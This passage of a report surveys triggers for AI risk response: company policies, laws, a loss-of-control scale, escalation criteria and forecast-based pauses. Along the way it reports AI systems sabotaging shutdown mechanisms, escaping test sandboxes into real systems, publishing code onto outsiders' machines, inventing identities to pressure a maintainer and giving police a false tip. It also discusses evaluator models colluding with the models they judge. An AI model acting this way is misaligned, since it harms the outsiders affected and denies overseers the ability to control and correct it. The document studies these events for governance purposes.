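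The last two points matter most for a trigger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and Anthropic then reports that it is low. If Anthropic would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk was low and 70% of the time when it was high, the report should reduce the outsider's estimate only to 7.6%. If Anthropic would instead rate just 10% of high risks as low, the estimate should fall to 1.2%. Nobody knows the real figures, but METR's findings suggest that they may be closer to the first case. If limited capabilities are the main reason for a low rating, the rating may become out of date as soon as a much more capable model arrives.

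METR's access showed the value of outside checks. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to make the kind of revisions to the public text that METR anticipated in its updated review. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. The company decides whether a model has passed that threshold, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time.

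### Proposals to slow down together

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. By late September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down so that safeguards could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. A joint slowdown would address companies' fear of falling behind competitors, but companies that agree to limit their work can face legal trouble. TechSpot reported that Amodei's call had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Condon reported that President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" in the United States shortly after agreeing with China's leader to share information on AI dangers.

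The companies call this approach "pacing". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes it as joint action by laboratories combined with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each successive threshold. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by how well models predict text, but left the first threshold undefined. Without a figure and an agreed test, two companies could accept the limit but disagree about when to stop.

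That figure would be hard to choose. In a paper dated 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Regulators can count operations more easily than measure capabilities, but a model could stay under a limit on operations if its developer had found a more efficient way to train it.

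### Triggers in law

Lawmakers have so far relied mostly on the amount of computing used in training and on incidents that have already happened:

| Rule | Condition | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will | The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | The developer reports it within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
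| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Training uses more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer publishes safety information when it releases the model |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer reports it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Officials judge how urgent a danger is, how it may develop and how much harm it could do | They issue a blue, yellow, orange or red warning and prepare accordingly |

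The two computing thresholds are the easiest to measure. The EU's also involves prediction, since a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold. Companies plan their training runs, so they can predict this far more easily than whether anyone will misuse the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with such laws, uses legal computing thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

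If Kaplan's figures include all the training that California's law counts, the threshold in the law's definition of a frontier model is too high to include most of the Claude models released in 2026. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would include more of them, but it would also include many less capable models.

SB 53 also defines a danger level, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't attach a probability to "material". Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and fires. The law lets the state seek fines from companies that break the rules, but it doesn't let officials order a pause when the risk rises.

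China's general emergency law divides officials' work into prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. Under the two highest warning colours, orange and red, officials can put rescue teams on standby, move people out of danger and close places at risk. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security risks alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Officials have to consider how a danger is likely to develop, so the warning phase depends on a forecast. But neither the law nor the plan specifies a probability or model capability at which an AI warning should go from yellow to orange. Officials would have to decide largely by judgement, as the US secretary of homeland security did under the old colour scale.

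OpenAI now supports compulsory capability triggers. It has called on Congress to pass national safety requirements based on what models can do, and has backed several California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. A law based on capabilities would cover a dangerous model even if its developer had used little computing power. It would also need someone other than the developer to test the model, and would have to specify what happens when the tests can't rule out the danger.

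## Warning scales and forecast triggers proposed for AI

The triggers in company policies and laws mostly apply to one developer or one model at a time. Several groups outside the companies have proposed systems that would cover the whole field. Some are based on what AI models have already done, and others on forecasts of what may happen.

### A scale for loss of control

People have lost control of an AI system when it has gone beyond its authorised limits and they can no longer stop it or undo what it has done. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offer a scale for tracking this danger. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Analysts list the kinds of behaviour that would worry them, then look for documented cases. The list has seven indicators:

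| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals of its own while appearing to cooperate |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control |
| Deception | Misleads people by misrepresenting or leaving out key information |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help without authorisation |
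| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, after doing well in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe while in use |

The documented cases range from striking to ordinary. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, because the assistant finishes the code but misses the goal of making it secure. One analysis found security flaws in about 12% of the AI-generated code it examined. Because the indicator is so broad, common programming mistakes could raise the level on the scale.

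The level depends on where the behaviour appears and how much of it there is. "Production" means systems in real use:

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; cases in real use remain sporadic |
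| 3, high | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or signs that once were rare now appear more often or in more sophisticated forms |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
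| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrective measures don't work and harm is occurring at scale; and/or a system has successfully pursued misaligned goals, with effects that spread through other systems |

Up to level 3, people can still regain control by stepping in promptly, but from level 4 they can't return the system to a safe state "without destructive measures". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. But Verma also says that at level 4 the ability to change course "may start to break down", which is a weaker condition than having lost it.

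No level has a probability or an action attached. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority, but they don't connect that figure to any level. They intend the scale to help governments and companies choose proportionate safeguards, and leave the safeguards themselves to later publications. The scale therefore grades present conditions, much as New Zealand's volcanic alert levels do, and doesn't give the chance of reaching a higher level within a given time.

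The institute saw the need for such a scale in two tabletop exercises in April and June 2025, in which participants faced an urgent loss-of-control scenario at a leading AI laboratory. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do, and that there was a gap in people's understanding of the consequences. The exercises took place before the institute published the scale, so they couldn't test whether different officials using it would choose the same level.

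### The incidents of summer 2026

The institute applied the scale to real events on 6 August 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) covers three sets of incidents, all of which began in tests:

- **OpenAI.** Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment and into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days while trying to solve an internal hacking challenge.
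- **Anthropic.** A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that ran on fifteen outsiders' systems. Its reasoning had noted that doing this on the real internet would be an attack, but it then concluded that the environment was staged.
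- **The UK AI Security Institute**, a government body that tests advanced models. It recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests with internet access, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code.

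The Institute for Security and Technology placed these incidents at level 2. Its reasons were that the behaviour had reached production systems and that all the cases showed unauthorised resource acquisition. But the institute's own account of the facts meets several of the criteria for higher levels:

| Criterion | Did the incidents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Level 3: consistent pattern across production incidents | Probably, if a test that reaches real systems counts as a production incident |
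| Level 3: two or more indicators together | Yes; the institute found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the British one |
| Level 3: greater frequency or sophistication | Probably; earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle and given up |
| Level 4: widespread production incidents | No |
| Level 4: three or more indicators in one case | Yes, in the British case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation |
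| Level 4: strategic concealment | Arguably, because of the false identities |
| Level 4: measurable harm | Unclear; the British institute found no evidence of harm, but other agents had broken into real systems |
| Level 4: operating outside limits and undermining safety mechanisms | Arguably, in the escape from OpenAI's test environment |

Level 3 fits best. The British case qualifies for level 4 if meeting one of that level's first four conditions is enough, but the scale separates them with semicolons and doesn't say whether it is. Reversibility counts against level 4, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion, the software package was online for only about an hour, and a maintainer rejected the malicious code. Counting indicators and asking about reversibility can therefore give different levels for the same event.

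Level 1 is only for behaviour confined to research and controlled evaluations, and these agents had reached outsiders' computers. One argument for a lower level is that ordinary customers' agents might behave better, because the incidents came from unusual conditions. Testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Anthropic reported more cases in October, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Claude had given police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic had found such actions in internal use as well as in evaluations.

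The scale also mixes a criterion for one incident ("three or more indicators in a single case") with a criterion for the whole industry ("widespread production incidents"). An institute that wanted to attach actions to the levels would have to separate the two, because one alarming incident might call for an investigation at one company, while a widespread pattern might call for new rules for all companies. In August no action depended on whether the institute chose level 2 or level 3, and it used its rating to ask for attention and better disclosure.

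### When to call in other countries

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, do attach an outcome to each assessment. Their question is when a government should stop handling an AI incident alone. An official works through eight criteria in order and ends by escalating the incident to an international response, sending other countries an alert, or discarding it:

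1. *Did AI help to cause the incident?* If not, discard it. If the evidence is unclear, keep it while investigating.
2. *Is the system in scope?* Some laws exclude military uses, but this framework excludes nothing.
3. *Does it need immediate escalation?* It does if AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken a dangerous model's weights and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
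4. *Is it part of a pattern?* If a related incident shares its cause, assess them together. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar type of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. *Is the harm severe or catastrophic?* If so, escalate.
6. *Does stopping its spread require other countries' help?* If so, escalate.
7. *Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others that require a joint response?* If so, escalate.
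8. *Was it a near miss that reveals a danger others may share?* If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard it.

Under these criteria, the British case would lead to at least an alert, because the maintainer narrowly prevented harm and other developers' agents might try the same thing. An official would also have to ask whether the case shared a cause with the Hugging Face break-in and, if so, judge their combined harm.

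The criteria are more precise about reversibility than the loss-of-control scale is. Gomez and colleagues ask separately whether anyone can stop the process causing harm, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can recover. The answers may differ. For example, a company might cut off a runaway model's internet access within an hour but still be unable to correct the model, and public trust might take years to return. When officials don't yet know how much of the damage is permanent, they use the worst estimate that fits the first reports, because they could lose their only chance to act if the rating is mistakenly low.

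#### Rules that miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and found three patterns that can cause rules to miss serious incidents.

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may discover the theft the same day but never see what the thieves do with the model. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) explain that their immediate triggers don't require confirmed harm because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from theft to attack.

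Judging each incident separately can understate the total harm. For example, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others without consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. The total harm was severe even though no single user had to do much.

Legal terms make poor triggers when nobody can test them quickly. The EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, includes infringing "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and an official can't determine in an afternoon whether that has happened. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance.

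A shorter version of the paper adds a fourth pattern, in which rules are written for separate events and so miss continuous harm. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no particular day marked the start of an incident. For harm like this, regulators would need to agree on a normal rate and decide how large a rise should trigger a response.

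Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Under the shorter version of the criteria, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the three was a reported failure by OpenAI to tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped detect the danger but had not helped cause it, so the case failed the first criterion. The researchers warn that other assessors might reach different answers, and ten past cases are a small test. They also found incidents that no developer could have reported, including a Russian influence campaign that was discovered through intelligence work, journalism and media audits.

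The criteria contain no probabilities. The researchers chose the immediate triggers because they think catastrophic harm is likely to follow if nobody acts, but an official applying those triggers only has to establish what has already happened.

### Pausing development on a forecast

Abaluck wants regulators to act before an incident occurs. A government agency, or a contractor working for one, would build several automated forecasters from leading AI models. These "evaluators" could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes at every leading laboratory. Each would separately forecast the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratory carried on as planned, and the results would appear on a dashboard.

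When the probability passed a threshold, the laboratory would have to pause further development of its most advanced models while people did a thorough audit. It could resume once the forecast had stayed below the threshold for a fixed period. This forecast must estimate the chance of disaster if work resumes, since the chance during the pause might be almost zero only because work has stopped. For example, if the threshold is 1%, a laboratory that pauses at 1.4% can restart once new safeguards bring the forecast for resumed work down to 0.7% and it stays there for the required time. Abaluck specifies no such waiting period before a pause begins, so a single erratic forecast could stop a laboratory for weeks.

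Abaluck treats a 10% chance of extinction within a year as a clear case but otherwise leaves the threshold open. The rule for combining different dangers also needs to be set in advance, and one option Abaluck mentions is to use the highest probability on the dashboard. Like separate triggers for each laboratory, this could miss a large combined risk. Four independent dangers at 0.9% each would stay under a 1% threshold, although the chance of at least one occurring would be about 3.6%.

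#### Checking the evaluators

Abaluck would not let the evaluators control anything until they had shown that they could forecast at least as well as people. They would face questions that resolve fairly soon:

- With inside information, can they beat public forecasts of when a new model will come out, how it will score on future benchmarks, or how its release will affect company valuations?
- Can they predict steps towards a catastrophe, such as small biosecurity failures or a model's success in persuading people to buy a product? Another possible question is how much a model can speed up AI training. Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person.
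- On both sets of questions, can they beat superforecasters and prediction markets?

These tests would measure the value of inside access, which ForecastBench doesn't. Until the evaluators passed, superforecasters would also make predictions, though less often. Laboratories could also run internal prediction markets and give staff money they had to use for trading. None of this would show that the evaluators' forecasts of a disaster killing a million people were accurate, but it could expose bad evaluators before a regulator relied on them.

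#### Collusion, secrecy and concealment

An evaluator might collude with the model it is judging, for example by giving a falsely low forecast in return for some benefit. Abaluck proposes using evaluators from different developers, keeping their identities secret from the laboratories, and responding harshly to any sign that evaluators are communicating with the models they judge. Secrecy would help less than it seems, because so few companies make good enough models that a laboratory could guess which ones the agency was using. Evaluators trained on much of the same text might also make the same mistakes without colluding.

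Laboratories would also worry about their secrets. OpenAI would not want a Claude model reading its code if Anthropic could learn from the results. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in highly secure environments with no outgoing network connection, and release only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. The summer's incidents make this harder to rely on, because OpenAI's agents also escaped from an isolated environment. An evaluator that escaped, or a spy who broke in, could access the research of every leading laboratory.

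A company that feared a pause could hide its most worrying results from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes audits to check that the records are complete, with fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. A model might also hide code without being told to, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. Evaluators would have to allow for hidden code in their forecasts, which means estimating the risk from evidence they haven't seen.

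### A limit on speed

A regulator could also slow development by degrees, rather than only pausing it or letting it continue. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this mathematically. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful, and can't scale it back down. People learn about the technology both by using it more widely and by waiting.

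A small example shows why the balance matters. Suppose a technology at full scale brings society a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If everyone will learn the truth after a year, the average results over two years are:

- *Scaling up at once:* 2 × (80% × 10 − 20% × 30) = 4.
- *Waiting a year, then scaling up only if it is safe:* 80% × 10 = 8.

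Society should wait, but if the firm would bear only 5 of the loss each year, it expects a payoff of 14 from scaling up immediately and 8 from waiting. It therefore won't wait unless someone makes it.

If the danger can be discovered only by using the technology, releasing it at a tenth of full scale for the first year would bring an average of 0.2 that year and 7.4 the next, or 7.6 in total. The second-year figure includes the possibility that the technology proves dangerous and stays at a tenth of full scale. Scaling up at once would still bring 4, and waiting a year and then scaling up without new information would bring only 2. The best limit would therefore permit a small release but not a large one.

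The regulator in the model caps the technology's scale in each period and can change the cap as evidence arrives, which makes it an "adaptive speed limit". The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's. The cap stops the firm from going too fast but lets it go slower. A firm that chooses to go slower may have seen a danger the regulator missed, and because the firm has less to lose from harm than society does, society benefits from its caution.

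When the number of possible scales is limited, they also prove that, of the rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A rigid five-year ban may look sensible today and stop making sense after two years of good evidence. A cap based on current knowledge doesn't hold the regulator to a commitment it has come to regret.

Abaluck cites this work and presents conditional forecasts as a way to set such limits. In a combined system, a rising forecast would lower the limit in steps, down to a full pause. But the model has one measure of scale and a single firm that always obeys the limit, while real regulators have no agreed measure and face competing firms, some of them abroad. The proofs also give no figures for AI, so a regulator would still have to estimate how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do.

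### Sentinel's forecasters and emergency team

Sentinel, a small non-profit, tried to connect forecasts to action without waiting for a regulator. It planned to have one team forecast catastrophes of every kind, including those caused by AI, and alert a second team when the danger seemed high enough. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* describes the people wanted for the second team as capable, independent and able to drop their other work at short notice. In quiet times they would take part in occasional exercises. In an emergency they might advise governments or help carry out existing plans, such as turning wood into food if something blocked out the sun.

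For *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, software collects millions of news items each week, AI models pick out the important ones, and forecasters add probabilities. In April 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) reported a 14% chance that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual estimates ranging from 5% to 25%. The forecasters also gave a 1.6% chance that a cyberattack would be followed within ten trading days by a fall of at least 27% in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

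Sentinel combines individual estimates using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single high figure than the ordinary average does. For the four forecasters in the earlier example, the ordinary average is about 0.26%, but the geometric mean is only about 0.018%. Like AIRO's median, the geometric mean is therefore not the right figure for the cost-loss rule.

The link between forecast and response is much weaker at Sentinel. It gives each weekly report a colour, and says green means it sees no signs of a global catastrophe approaching in the short term. The April report was yellow. When a reader asked in March what the colours meant, a reply on Sentinel's behalf called them "a bit undefined". Sentinel's website describes its emergency team as "somewhat inactive" and says the team may still need a leader. Sentinel lists nine team members but has not published a probability at which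 they must start work.

Sentinel could test a response tied in advance to a forecast. It could announce that if the 14% estimate for a major cyberattack reached 20%, the emergency team would spend two days checking whether a few hospitals could work without their computers. A false alarm would waste little time or money, and the exercise would show how quickly the members responded and whether the hospitals found the help useful.

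### How the four systems compare

The loss-of-control scale and the escalation criteria use evidence of what has happened, so people can apply them today. The other two use probabilities, but neither has a set figure at which anyone must act:

| | Loss-of-control scale | Escalation criteria | Abaluck's evaluators | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Documented behaviour of AI systems | Incidents and near misses | Automated forecasts using laboratories' internal records | News and forecasters' judgement |
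| Place | Any laboratory or product | Any country, with attention to effects across borders | Danger from a named laboratory or model; harm anywhere | The whole world |
| Threshold | Written criteria, some of them ambiguous | Yes-or-no questions and a severity scale | A probability, not yet chosen | Loosely defined colours |
| Attached action | None | International response or an alert | Pause and audit | Work by an emergency team |
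| Test so far | Placing the summer 2026 incidents at level 2 | Ten past incidents, with variations | Models' accuracy on public questions, without inside access | Weekly forecasts, with a largely inactive emergency team |
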